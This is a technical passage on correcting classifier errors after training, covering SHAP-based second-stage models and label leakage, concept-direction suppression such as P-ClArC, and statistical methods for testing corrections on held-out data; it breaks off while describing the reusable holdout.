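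With more than two classes, SHAP gives a separate explanation for each class, and engineers have to choose which ones the second classifier receives. In *SHAP-based explanations to improve classification systems*, Apicella, Giugliano and colleagues (2023) showed how much this choice matters. They used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small pictures of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. Their base classifier was EfficientNet-B2, an image network they trained further on these pictures.

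The method froze every layer of the base network except the last. A second, smaller network condensed each SHAP explanation into a short list of numbers, and a new final layer predicted the label from this list and the frozen layers' features. Each picture's explanation took 2,000 evaluations of the base network to compute.

The table shows the results on the 10,000 test pictures. The numbers of errors follow from the accuracies.

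| Explanation given to the second classifier | Accuracy | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| none (base classifier) | 97.15% | 285 |
| for the true class | 98.64% | 136 |
| for the class that the base classifier predicted | 97.06% | 294 |
| average over all classes, weighted by their scores | 97.21% | 279 |

Using the explanation for the true class removed more than half of the errors. But nobody can choose this explanation for a new picture without already knowing its class. The other two explanations don't require the true class. Using one added nine errors, and using the other removed six, a reduction that could easily be chance.

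Apicella and colleagues present the first result as an experimental upper limit on what SHAP explanations could contribute, and as evidence that they contain useful information. However, the choice of explanation reveals the label by itself. The invented spam filter shows this most clearly. The log-odds of genuine mail are the log-odds of spam with the sign reversed, so the SHAP values also change sign:

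| Message | True class | "Verify" | Link | Known sender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bank notice | genuine | −2.4 | −1.2 | +0.5 |
| faked notice | spam | +2.4 | +1.2 | −0.5 |

The two messages have identical features, but a second classifier that receives the explanation for the true class can tell them apart by the sign of the first number alone. It would classify all 30 messages in the group correctly without learning anything about mail.

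The leak is less obvious with ten classes, but it is still there. The SHAP values for a class add up to that class's score minus its average score. Suppose the base classifier gives a picture scores of 0.6 for dog and 0.3 for cat, and both classes have an average score of 0.1. An explanation that adds up to 0.5 must be for dog, and one that adds up to 0.2 must be for cat. The new final layer can estimate the scores from the features it receives, so it could in principle work out which class somebody chose to explain. The 98.64% is therefore a limit on what this system can do when the answer is partly revealed, rather than on what explanations can add.

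Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, study such label leakage in general. They prove that, with explanations for the true class, a few selected features can predict the label better than all the features together. The explanation gives low values to features that count against the true class, so the selection leaves them out. In their example, a patient's discharge summary contains the phrase "denies chest pain". If the patient did return to hospital, an explanation for that outcome may leave out "denies", which could raise the apparent chance of return from 55% to 80%.

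They looked for this effect in heart recordings, photographs of the retina and discharge summaries. For each case, they kept only the features with the highest attributions for the true class and had a separate model predict the label from them. With many of the seven methods they tested, including widely used ones, predictions from the kept features were better than predictions from all the features. Errors in the separate model could explain part of this improvement. But with two methods that don't explain one chosen class, the improvement was smaller or absent, which suggests that leakage is the main cause.

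Explanations for the predicted class cannot leak the true label in this way, because the input determines the predicted class. Jethani and colleagues prove this too, but they show that such explanations can make the predicted class look more likely than it is. This matters when a person makes the final decision. A doctor who reads only the highlighted parts of a patient's notes may see the reasons for predicting death and miss the signs of recovery.

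Before training a second-stage classifier, engineers can check for leaks by asking whether they could compute each of its inputs for a new case with an unknown label.

### Correcting from the output scores alone

A second-stage classifier doesn't need attributions. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026), in *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, used only the base classifier's probabilities for the classes. Their aim was to reduce errors between two broad classes, such as calling a malignant skin lesion benign, which do more harm than confusing two kinds of benign lesion. The method works as follows:

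1. The base classifier, a ResNet-50 image network, gives a probability for every class.
2. An error detector made of boosted decision trees predicts from these probabilities whether the most likely class is wrong.
3. If so, a second boosted model predicts whether the true class belongs to the other broad class.
4. If it does, the system switches to the most probable class within the other broad class. In all other cases it keeps the original label.

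They tested this on 37 breeds of cats and dogs, seven types of skin lesion, and four grades of prostate tissue, from healthy to severe cancer. For the pets, they trained on an existing collection of pictures and tested on 18,500 from the web.

| Images | Accuracy on exact classes | Accuracy on broad classes | Errors between broad classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 76.9% → 77.6% | 90.0% → 90.8% | 1,843 → 1,702 |
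| Skin lesions | 79.2% → 83.5% | 85.5% → 90.4% | 220 → 145 |
| Prostate tissue | 68.4% → 69.2% | 91.0% → 92.1% | 191 → 167 |

The extra models added less than 2% to the computing time. On skin lesions, exact accuracy rose by over four points. Neither Arslan and colleagues nor Apicella and colleagues improved on the first classifier by that much using explanations available in practice, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

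These gains are consistent with the information argument. The probabilities contain no information that the image doesn't, but the base classifier may not make the best use of them. Suppose it gives a lesion a probability of 0.40 for melanoma, 0.35 for an ordinary mole and 0.25 for another benign growth. It will output melanoma, although the two benign probabilities add up to 0.60. A second model can learn to detect such cases. Engineers could also add up the probabilities in each broad class, which requires no training, but the paper doesn't test how much of the gain this rule alone would achieve.

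It does compare the full system with a ResNet-50 trained only to tell benign from malignant lesions. The ResNet-50 was right 89.4% of the time and the full system 90.4%, a difference of about 15 of the 1,512 test images. A more suitable base classifier would therefore have achieved most of the improvement on broad classes, though it wouldn't name the type of lesion.

The overall figures also don't show that the mix of errors changed. Benign lesions classified as malignant fell from 153 to 75, but malignant lesions classified as benign rose from 67 to 70. If only these two kinds of error matter, the correction reduces total harm as long as missing a malignant lesion is less than 26 times as harmful as a false alarm. Some doctors might put the ratio higher for melanoma. On prostate tissue, by contrast, missed cancers fell from 136 to 115.

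How much the method helps depends on how well both extra models work. Judging from its reported scores, the error detector caught about 39% of the errors on skin lesions, 28% on pets and only 10% on prostate tissue. The model that recognises errors between broad classes did well on both medical tasks but poorly on pets, so both models worked reasonably well only on skin lesions.

### Training the second model on the base classifier's training data

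Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates trained both extra models on the base classifier's outputs for its own training images. This saves labelled data, but a classifier usually does better on examples it has already seen, so a model trained this way learns from outputs unlike those it will receive in use. *Probability calibration*, in the manual for the software library scikit-learn, warns against this for models that recalibrate scores, because a calibrator fitted to the classifier's own training samples will produce probabilities too close to 0 and 1.

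Error detectors may also have little to learn from, because the base classifier may make few or no errors on its training data. In *Learning to Predict Trustworthiness with Steep Slope Loss*, Luo, Wong and colleagues (2021) trained detectors on ImageNet's training images with three common loss functions. On new images, the detectors accepted almost all correct predictions, but also almost all wrong ones. One detector accepted every wrong prediction, about 16% of the total. Luo and colleagues partly attribute this to the large majority of correct predictions in the training data, and propose a loss function that better separates correct predictions from wrong ones.

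The same problem may have limited the CIFAR-10 experiment. Apicella and colleagues don't mention using separate pictures to train the second classifier. On pictures that the base classifier almost always gets right, the explanation for the predicted class is nearly always also the explanation for the true class. A second classifier trained on such pictures would learn to choose the class that the explanation supports, and so repeat the base classifier's errors on new pictures.

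Held-out data avoid this, but they don't always give a better detector. *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (2019) compared detectors trained on the base classifier's training data with detectors trained on a held-out 10%. The measure is the area under the precision–recall curve for finding errors, where higher is better:

| Dataset and base network | Detector trained on training data | Detector trained on held-out data |
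|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits), simple network | 57.3% | 33.4% |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 43.9% | 34.2% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 50.7% | 48.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 49.9% | 48.9% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 73.7% | 73.9% |
| CamVid (street scenes) | 50.3% | 50.2% |

Held-out data gave worse results than training data on five of the six datasets. On MNIST, the base networks were right more than 97% of the time on both training and held-out images, so the small held-out set contained very few errors. On CIFAR-100, held-out data gave slightly better results. The network was right on 95.6% of the training images but only 66.0% of the held-out ones, so the 5,000 held-out images contained about 1,700 errors, nearly as many as the 45,000 training images.

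These detectors also relied less on errors than most detectors do, because they learned to predict the probability that the base network gives to the true class, rather than the labels "right" and "wrong". That probability varies even among correct predictions, so the detectors could learn something from every training image. Using the training data might have done more harm to a detector trained only on "right" and "wrong".

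Setting aside more data solves the shortage of errors but leaves less for training the base classifier. Lebedev, Kazantsev and Stasenko (2025), in *Error correction in multiclass image classification of facial emotion on unbalanced samples*, reserved a quarter of their 15,339 photographs for the second model. They trained the base network on six of seven emotions, and then trained a boosted model on its internal features to restore the missing one. To judge the results, they use separate measures for the good and the harm that a correction does:

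- *Gain* is the share of the base classifier's errors that the correction repairs.
- *Harm* is the share of its correct outputs that the correction breaks.

Lebedev and colleagues compute gain and harm for each class. Over all messages, relabelling the invented filter's group of 30 as genuine has a gain of 24% (24/100) and a harm of 0.3% (6/1,900). In the experiment on emotions, average harm ranged from 0.1% to 6%, depending on the missing emotion, but it was much higher for some classes. When happiness was the missing emotion, the second model turned 12.4% of the correct predictions for sadness into errors.

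Engineers who train the base classifier themselves can avoid the trade-off with out-of-fold predictions. They divide the training data into, say, five parts, train a copy of the classifier on four of them, and record its outputs for the fifth. Repeating this for each part gives every training example an output from a copy that wasn't trained on it. scikit-learn offers this for calibration, and *Shapley based feature augmentation* describes a two-stage method that adds out-of-fold predictions and their Shapley values to the original features. The copies differ slightly from the final classifier, so their errors may differ too.

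The company that rents its spam filter can't train copies of it, so its second-stage classifier would have to learn from the development set, where the filter made only 100 errors.

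## Suppressing a misleading feature inside the model at prediction time

Engineers with access to a neural network's internals can remove a misleading feature partway through the calculation, instead of using a second-stage classifier after the base classifier has produced its output. Each layer of a network produces a list of numbers, called activations, that it passes to the next layer. The correction changes this list at one chosen layer, and the remaining layers then compute the output as usual. The correction leaves all the weights unchanged, so it requires no retraining.

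Suppressing a feature requires access to the model's internals, so the company that rents its spam filter can't do it, because it sees only the outputs. Engineers also need to know which feature to suppress. They may have found it with SpRAy, for instance, and then confirmed that it causes errors.

### Estimating a concept direction

Suppose a network relies on a watermark. If adding the watermark changes the activations in roughly the same way in every picture, that change is the watermark's *concept direction*. (Researchers usually say concept activation vector, or CAV.) To estimate it, engineers run pictures with and without the watermark through the network up to the chosen layer and compare the two sets of activations. There are two common methods:

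- Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart, and use its weights as the direction.
- Subtract the mean activations without the watermark from the mean activations with it.

Delzer and Bender express the difference of means as the covariance between the activations and a yes-or-no label for the feature, divided by the label's variance. They prefer it to a linear classifier's weights, which are more sensitive to noise. Those weights are chosen to best separate the two sets, which can include cancelling out noise unrelated to the watermark.

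Both sets of pictures should show the same class. If all the watermarked pictures showed horses and the others didn't, the direction would mix "watermark" with "horse", and removing it would also remove some of the model's information about horses.

Bareeva and colleagues checked such estimates on photographs of skin lesions, some of which show light reflections. They pasted reflections into clean images, recorded how the activations of a ResNet18 network changed, and compared these changes with the estimated direction using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The difference of means scored 0.47 when computed from existing images and 0.62 when computed from images with pasted reflections. The linear classifier scored 0.33 and 0.34, respectively. For band-aids, the best estimate reached only 0.41. The test favours estimates from pasted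 images because it also uses pasted images.

### Projecting the feature out

Anders and colleagues introduced a family of corrections called Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), which they first circulated in 2019 and published in a journal in 2022. The version that needs no further training is Projective ClArC, or P-ClArC. It replaces the activations a with

h(a) = a − vvᵀ(a − z)

- a is the list of activations for one input.
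- v is the concept direction, scaled to length 1.
- z is the mean of the activations for examples without the feature.
- vᵀ(a − z) is a single number, the distance from z to a measured along v. To compute it, one multiplies the matching entries of v and a − z and adds up the products.

The formula moves a back along v by this distance. Afterwards, every input has the same amount of v as the average example without the feature, so the later layers can't use v to tell inputs apart.

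Suppose an invented network distinguishes horses from landscapes, and the chosen layer has only two activations, a₁ and a₂. The later layers compute the log-odds of "horse" as a₁ − 3. A watermark adds (3, 4) to the activations, which has length 5, so v = (0.6, 0.8). Horse pictures without a watermark average z = (5, 1). A landscape with a watermark has activations (4, 8) and log-odds of 1, so the network calls it a horse. The correction gives:

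- a − z = (−1, 7)
- vᵀ(a − z) = 0.6 × (−1) + 0.8 × 7 = 5
- h(a) = (4, 8) − 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1, 4)

The log-odds fall to −2, and the network now correctly calls the picture a landscape. The table shows the effect on other pictures as well:

| Picture | Activations | Log-odds of "horse" | Corrected activations | Corrected log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| horse, no watermark | (5, 1) | 2 | (5, 1) | 2 |
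| horse, watermark | (8, 5) | 5 | (5, 1) | 2 |
| landscape, no watermark | (1, 4) | −2 | (1, 4) | −2 |
| landscape, watermark | (4, 8) | 1 | (1, 4) | −2 |
| beach, no watermark | (2, 0) | −1 | (3.56, 2.08) | 0.56 |

The first four pictures are classified correctly because the difference between an unwatermarked horse and an unwatermarked landscape, (4, −3), is at right angles to v (0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × (−3) = 0). P-ClArC assumes that every other feature is also at right angles to v, which Anders and colleagues call a "strong assumption".

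The assumption fails for the beach picture, which has no watermark but contains less of v than the average horse picture without one. The correction therefore adds some of v, and the network now classifies the picture as a horse. Researchers call such harm to clean inputs *collateral damage*.

The correction affects every input in this way because it is equivalent to a fixed change in the next layer, as Anders and colleagues show for logistic regression. In the example, the corrected log-odds are 0.64a₁ − 0.48a₂ − 0.72, which is a different linear formula.

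P-ClArC therefore suits only features that should never count. In the invented spam filter, removing "verify" this way would be like deleting the word from all mail. Spam from an unknown sender that contains "verify" but no link would then score 0.27 instead of 0.88 and reach the inbox.

### What the original experiments showed

Anders and colleagues first tested P-ClArC on handwritten digits. They trained ten networks, colouring 20% of the training images of a different digit for each. When they coloured half or all of the test images, the corrected networks were more accurate on average than the uncorrected ones. Removing a random direction instead made accuracy much worse.

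They then used VGG-16, a network trained on ImageNet. Many ImageNet pictures of stoles (a kind of shawl) show them on a mannequin. To simulate this shortcut in other pictures, the researchers added the concept direction for "mannequin head" to the activations at one layer. On a scale where the largest output for a picture is 1, the average output for the true class fell from 0.91 to 0.48, while the output for "stole" rose from 0.11 to 0.53. P-ClArC brought the true class back up to 0.87 and "stole" back down to 0.11.

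However, P-ClArC removes anything added along v, whatever v represents, so this recovery was almost guaranteed. Anders and colleagues recognised the problem and used heatmaps to check what each direction had captured. The direction for mannequin heads matched its target well at a late layer. Simpler features, such as the outline of a laptop lid, were clearer at earlier layers.

The heatmaps also showed that, at a late layer, the correction mainly reduced the network's reliance on a blue stole rather than on the rounded image corners. All the example pictures of stoles with rounded corners showed the same person in that blue stole. A concept direction captures whatever the examples have in common, so engineers need varied examples.

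The same paper describes Augmentative ClArC, which adds the feature to training examples of all classes and then trains the later layers further. This lets the network learn to use other features, but unlike suppression at prediction time, it requires retraining.

### Correcting only when a condition holds

Bareeva and colleagues addressed collateral damage with Reactive ClArC, or R-ClArC, which leaves the activations alone unless a condition holds. They tested three conditions:

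- The *class condition* holds if the network predicts a class that the misleading feature goes with in the training data.
- The *artefact condition* holds if a separate linear classifier detects the feature in the activations.
- The combined condition requires both.

To remove several features at once, they put the directions side by side in a table V and used

h(a) = a − V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ(a − z)

The factor (VᵀV)⁻¹ prevents the formula from subtracting the overlap between two directions twice.

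Their skin images came from ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 photographs in eight classes, and the misleading features were band-aids, skin-marker lines and reflections. They tested three networks on clean images and on a set in which they had pasted a reflection into every image. Each cell in the table shows accuracy on clean images first, then accuracy on images with reflections.

| Correction | ResNet18 | VGG16 | EfficientNet-B0 |
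|---|---|---|---|
| none | 83.3% / 50.1% | 79.5% / 20.1% | 85.3% / 57.9% |
| everywhere (P-ClArC) | 61.0% / 45.1% | 63.8% / 56.8% | 51.5% / 51.7% |
| class condition | 83.3% / 59.5% | 78.2% / 47.7% | 78.6% / 65.7% |
| artefact condition | 83.0% / 46.2% | 79.2% / 27.6% | 83.5% / 59.8% |
| both conditions | 83.0% / 50.3% | 79.2% / 27.4% | 84.4% / 63.0% |

Correcting everywhere lowered ResNet18's accuracy on clean images from 83.3% to 61.0%, while the combined condition kept it at 83.0%. EfficientNet-B0 did even worse, with an accuracy of 51.5% and an F1 of 8.5%. One would expect these scores from a classifier that gives every image the most common of the eight labels.

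The damage is unsurprising because clean images varied considerably along the supposed "reflection" direction. Pale skin and white patches had high values along it, and both may matter for the diagnosis.

On images with reflections, correcting every image raised VGG16's accuracy from 20.1% to 56.8%, whereas correcting only those that met the combined condition raised it to 27.4%. Bareeva and colleagues explain that a condition can fail to trigger when the correction is needed. The reflection detector was 93.4% accurate on held-out images, but it may have recognised the pasted reflections less well. Removing the reflection direction alone may also not have been enough, since P-ClArC removed all three directions from every image, whereas the artefact condition removes only those it detects.

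The better choice for VGG16 therefore depends on how common reflections are. Compared with correcting everywhere, the combined condition is 15.4 points better on clean images and 29.4 points worse on images with reflections. Correcting everywhere is more accurate overall only if more than about 34% of images have reflections (15.4/44.8). It is more accurate than the class condition only if more than about 61% do.

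A correction can also preserve accuracy on clean images because it has no effect. In another experiment with computer-generated birds, the researchers trained networks to predict one species whenever a green box was present. On ResNet18, the artefact condition raised accuracy on images with the box from 12.1% to 97.0% and lowered accuracy on clean images only from 98.8% to 97.6%. But on VGG16, the combined condition left accuracy unchanged at 98.8% on clean images and 27.3% on images with the box. No version of the correction improved accuracy on images with the box for VGG16 or EfficientNet-B0.

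On ResNet18, the class condition lowered accuracy on clean bird pictures to 40.1%, the same as correcting everywhere, because the direction for the green box overlapped with the features of the species that the box made the network predict. Clean pictures of that species triggered the condition, and the correction turned many right answers into wrong ones.

Attributions could make the condition stricter, so that the network suppresses the misleading feature for an input only if that feature contributed to the output. Bareeva and colleagues suggested this but didn't test it.

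### Work on concept directions since 2025

*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) describes a finer correction called SpuFix. It finds the main directions in which the activations for a class vary, and replaces the contribution α of each misleading direction with the smaller of α and 0. This blocks only positive contributions, so a watermark could no longer count as evidence for "horse", but its absence could still count as evidence against "horse".

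Another approach is to choose better directions. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, estimated the directions of many concepts together and penalised any that weren't at right angles. The penalty is

‖CCᵀ − I‖²

where each row of C is one direction of length 1 and I is the identity matrix. CCᵀ contains the cosine similarity of every pair of directions, so the penalty is the sum of the squared similarities between different concepts. If its weight is too high, the directions end up at right angles but no longer represent their concepts.

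They tested this on a network that recognises blond hair, using CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They added a timestamp to 40% of the pictures of blond people and 0.5% of the others. They also added a white box to half the pictures with a timestamp and 10% of those without, so that the directions for "timestamp" and "box" would overlap. P-ClArC with the ordinary direction helped slightly on pictures with timestamps but greatly reduced accuracy on clean ones. With the new direction, the network did well on both.

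This addresses the problem with the beach in the invented example, but the penalty can protect only features that have been labelled. CelebA has labels for 40 attributes, such as beards and neckties, while most datasets have far fewer. The timestamp was also artificial, so the result may not carry over to features that are harder to isolate.

Delzer and Bender (2026) compared five correction methods, including P-ClArC, using little training data. Methods based on explanations generally did better than the others, but the most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which requires retraining. This method alters images until the classifier's prediction changes. A person or another model then checks whether the true class has also changed, and the images whose true class hasn't changed are added to the training data.

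They also explain that P-ClArC needs no retraining in the original setting, where the misleading feature occurs in only one class, because moving all inputs to the side without the feature is enough. If the feature occurs in several classes, the decision boundary may be wrong on that side too, and engineers then have to keep training the layers after the correction. The earlier layers must stay fixed, or the network could learn to represent the feature in a new direction. Some features, such as a person's gender, have no "absent" state, so engineers have to choose arbitrarily which value to move all inputs towards.

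### Switching off attention heads in language models

Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, apply a related idea to overconfidence in language models. They switch off a few attention heads, the parts of a language model that combine information from different words. Their method, CoCHI, works as follows:

1. Run the model on multiple-choice questions and sort its answers into four groups: right or wrong, with high or low confidence. Keep up to ten examples of each.
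2. For each group, give every head a gate between 0 (off) and 1 (on), and adjust the gates so that the model still gives the same answers. Do this once with a penalty for open gates and once with a reward for them.
3. Treat a head as supporting a group's answers if its gate stays open both times.
4. List the heads that support the confident wrong answers and the heads that do not support the confident right ones.
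5. Switch off the 8 or 10 highest-ranked heads on this list for all new questions.

They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on five sets of questions. The table shows the results for LLaMA-3.1-8B, with temperature scaling for comparison. Temperature scaling doesn't change which answer the model prefers, so its accuracy is the same as the unmodified model's.

| Questions | Accuracy, temperature scaling → CoCHI | Calibration error, temperature scaling → CoCHI |
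|---|---|---|
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 60.1% → 61.2% | 0.057 → 0.049 |
| MedMCQA (medicine) | 57.5% → 57.7% | 0.056 → 0.037 |
| MedQA-USMLE (medicine) | 73.6% → 73.1% | 0.120 → 0.096 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 68.3% → 67.0% | 0.062 → 0.052 |
| SciQ (science) | 87.9% → 90.2% | 0.035 → 0.033 |

Calibration improved on all five sets, but accuracy changed little. On MMLU, the standard deviation of CoCHI's accuracy was over six points, far more than its 1.1-point gain.

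The effect on confident errors was also smaller than the paper's title suggests. When every answer in a group is wrong, the calibration error equals the average confidence, so its change shows how much confidence fell. Confidence in the errors fell on all five sets, but by less than it rose for right answers that had started with low confidence. Ren and colleagues don't report how many confident errors became right answers. They also count any score of at least 0.5 as high confidence, so many of these errors would have scores well below 0.95.

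The choice of heads matters a great deal. When Ren and colleagues switched off all the heads that supported confident wrong answers, accuracy on MMLU fell to 20.4%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The model apparently needs many of the same heads for its right answers. Switching off random heads gave 21.1%, but it is unclear whether this test switched off ten heads or many more. Comparing against ten random heads would show how much the selection contributes.

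Choosing among four answers is a form of classification, so the results are somewhat relevant to other classifiers. But CoCHI doesn't target a failure mode or a particular misleading feature, and like P-ClArC it changes the calculation for every input. It also can't be applied to convolutional networks such as ResNet18, which have no attention heads to switch off. Some other image classifiers have attention heads, but Ren and colleagues tested only language models.

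## Testing a correction without fitting it to the test set

Engineers need to know how any correction they build performs on inputs that nobody studied while building it. If they study the errors in a test set and then repair them, the score on that test set no longer measures this, even if nobody retrains a model.

Suppose a spam filter misclassifies 100 of 2,000 development messages, and the engineers add a rule that reverses its output whenever one of those exact texts arrives. The filter's weights stay the same, but accuracy on the development messages rises from 95% to 100%. Accuracy on new mail stays at about 95%, because the same texts rarely arrive again. Writing a less crude rule after reading a test error also fits the system to that test set.

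How much this matters depends on how engineers use the results. Suppose they write k corrections in advance and then test all of them on n examples. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give a standard bound for this case. The probability that any of the measured error rates is off by more than ε is at most

2k · e^(−2ε²n)

With 2,000 messages, the measured error rate for a single correction is within 3.0 percentage points of the true rate with 95% probability. For 50 corrections, the measured rates are all within 4.4 points of the true rates with the same probability. Comparing candidates that are fixed in advance therefore reduces precision only slightly.

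The bound no longer holds if engineers design each correction after seeing how earlier ones did. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) also distinguishes this case from one where corrections are designed without seeing earlier results. Blum and Hardt show that adapting to the scores can make the reported result wrong by an amount that grows like √(k/n), much faster than the bound. Engineers who read individual errors learn far more than they would from scores alone.

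### Splitting the data and freezing the correction

The usual protection is to divide the labelled data into three sets:

| Set | What engineers use it for | When they may read individual examples |
|---|---|---|
| training | fitting the base classifier | at any time |
| development | finding failure modes, writing rules, fitting detectors, choosing thresholds | at any time |
| fresh test | measuring the effect of the finished correction | after recording the result |

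*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook, recommends keeping the test set in a "vault" until the end. Before opening it, the engineers should write down:

- the version of the base classifier
- every rule, with its condition, action and priority
- every threshold, including any averages needed to compute SHAP values
- the measure and the costs that will decide whether to use the correction.

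Thresholds are easy to overlook, but trying several on the test data and reporting the best result, as Arslan and colleagues did, means choosing the threshold using the test data.

If the result is disappointing, the engineers can't adjust a rule and rerun the same test. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) suggests keeping several test sets and turning each one into a validation set after use. Here the used test set would join the development set.

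The test messages should come from later weeks than the development messages, because the correction will run on future mail. They should also come from many sources, because 24 nearly identical notices from one bank are much weaker evidence than notices from 24 banks. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) describes a contest with a similar problem, in which the roughly 4,000 test examples were all recordings of the same seven people.

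Engineers can also look for groups of errors in one half of the development set and check them in the other half, saving the fresh test set for corrections that pass. However, each half would contain only about 15 of the 30 messages in the invented group. *Kaggle forecasting competitions* (2020) describes a similar arrangement with four sets, one of which gives only a summary score, so that nobody can study its individual errors.

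### How useless rules come to look good

Suppose engineers write 50 rules for a classifier with two classes. Each rule flips the outputs for ten cases, and no two rules cover the same case. The classifier gets half of such cases wrong in general, so on average each rule corrects five outputs and breaks five others.

By chance, some of the rules will look much better than that. Ten cases can turn out right or wrong in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely ways. Ten of these contain exactly 9 errors and one contains 10, so the probability that a given rule shows at least 9 errors is

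11/1,024 = 0.011

The probability that at least one of the 50 rules does so is

1 − (1 − 11/1,024)⁵⁰ = 0.42

On average, the best of the 50 rules has 8.4 errors in its ten cases. Engineers who keep every rule that repairs more outputs than it breaks will keep about 19 rules. Together, these rules reduce the number of errors by about 62 on the data used to choose them. The expected improvement on new data is zero, but someone who sees only those 19 rules cannot tell that.

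### McNemar's test

To test a correction on fresh data, engineers run the classifier with and without it on the same inputs. With two classes, every output that changes is either a repair or a new error. Unchanged outputs are equally accurate in both versions, so McNemar's test compares only the number of repairs, r, with the number of new errors, b.

If the correction makes no difference to accuracy, each changed output is as likely to be a repair as a new error, like a coin toss. The exact p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one:

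p = 2 × Σ C(r + b, i) / 2^(r + b)

The sum runs over i from the larger of r and b up to r + b, and C(r + b, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the changed outputs. (If r and b are equal, p is 1.)

The engineers apply the test to the rule that relabels every message with "verify", a link and a known sender as genuine:

| Messages | Repaired | Broken | Gain in accuracy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
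| 2,000 development | 24 | 6 | 0.9 points | 0.001 |
| 2,000 fresh | 16 | 12 | 0.2 points | 0.57 |

The p-value for the development messages is misleading. McNemar's test assumes that the engineers chose the rule without looking at these results, but they picked this group because its error rate was high. The fresh messages don't have this problem, and on them a split at least as uneven as 16 to 12 would occur 57% of the time if the rule made no difference.

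This doesn't prove that the rule is useless. If the true share of repairs among changed outputs is four in seven, the engineers would need about 380 changed outputs to have an 80% chance of a significant result. But they may not need to know whether the rule improves accuracy, because their decision depends on costs. The 95% confidence interval for the group's error rate, 0.39 to 0.73, is below 0.83, the rate above which flipping would cost less than leaving the outputs alone at the invented costs. The engineers can therefore rule out flipping. The whole interval is also within the range where referral costs least. For the 28 fresh messages, leaving the outputs alone costs 16, flipping them costs 60 and referring them costs 5.6.

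McNemar's test also saves labelling. The engineers can run both versions on 2,000 unlabelled messages and have people label only the 28 whose output changes. (They would still need labels for a random sample of all messages to estimate overall accuracy. With more than two classes, a correction can also replace one wrong label with another, which counts as neither a repair nor a new error.)

### When a rule makes no errors

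Suppose 12 of the 16 fresh notices, and none of the frauds, come from the listed domains of banks and payment services. The domain rule then makes no errors on the fresh data, but 12 messages are too few to show that it is safe.

If a rule's true error rate is q, the probability of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − q)ⁿ. The highest error rate that is still plausible at the 95% level is the one that makes this probability 0.05:

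(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 12 messages it gives a limit of 25%, compared with the exact limit of 22%. The 20 development messages that also matched the rule don't count, because the engineers wrote the rule after reading them.

To justify choosing the domain rule over referral, the engineers need the 74 fraud-free cases calculated earlier. At 12 cases per 2,000 messages, they would need about 12,300 messages. Collecting those would take just over six weeks if the company receives 2,000 a week, but people would have to label only the 74 cases.

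### Nested cross-validation

If labelled data are too scarce for a separate test set, nested cross-validation can make better use of them:

1. Divide the data into, say, five parts and set one aside.
2. Run the entire search on the other four, including finding groups, writing rules and choosing thresholds. To compare candidates, divide these four parts again.
3. Apply the resulting correction to the part set aside, and count repairs and new errors.
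4. Repeat the whole process for each of the other parts and add up the counts.

Each round may produce different rules, so the total measures how well the search works on average rather than how well any one rule works. The engineers then run the search once more on all the data to get the correction they will use.

This suits automated searches such as CRMiner, but not rules that people write by hand, because someone who has read the 30 messages can't forget them before the next round. The search also has to start again in each round. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues warn in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) that cross-validation doesn't prevent overfitting if people use the same data to select features and to test the final classifier.

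### Allowing for many candidates

Another approach is to require stronger evidence for each group when more groups are tested. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, introduced Slice Finder, a program that searches for groups on which a classifier has an unusually high loss. They point out that even eight tests at the usual 0.05 level have a 34% chance of at least one false positive (1 − 0.95⁸), and a search may involve thousands of tests.

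The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 50 rules, each needs a p-value of at most 0.05/50 = 0.001. A rule that covers ten cases would then need ten errors out of ten, which would happen by chance with probability 1/1,024. But many real failure modes would also fail such a strict test.

Slice Finder instead uses *alpha-investing*, which treats the permitted risk of false finds as a budget. The budget shrinks after a test with no significant result and grows after a significant one. Suppose the budget starts at 0.05 and the first group is tested at level 0.02. If the result isn't significant, the budget falls to about 0.03. If it is significant, a reward of 0.05 raises the budget to 0.10. The procedure keeps the expected number of false finds, divided by the expected number of all finds, below a chosen limit.

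The order of the tests matters because early successes add to the budget for later tests. Slice Finder starts with groups defined by a single condition and tests the largest of these first. It uses its whole budget on each test, on the assumption that most of the real problems will come early. It also skips groups whose loss is only slightly higher than elsewhere, since in a large dataset even a trivial difference can be statistically significant.

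On census data, alpha-investing found more of the real problems than the Bonferroni correction did, but it also produced more false positives. Its main advantage is that engineers don't need to know in advance how many groups they will test.

These methods all depend on a complete record of what the engineers tried. The three features of the invented filter allow 26 conditions, such as "has a link" or "has a link and a known sender". The development p-value of 0.0014 would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 26 tests, but not for 35 or more. Engineers who read messages and notice patterns consider many more possibilities than they write down, so nobody knows how many tests to correct for. Even if a group passes, its error rate will probably be less extreme on new data, because a stricter test doesn't remove the exaggeration from the measured rate.

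### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues proposed a way to ask many questions of one holdout set, which is labelled data kept apart for testing. Engineers can't see this set. They can only submit questions to a program called Thresholdout, such as "How accurate is the filter with this rule?" The program works as follows:

1. It computes the answer both on data that the engineers can see and on the holdout set.
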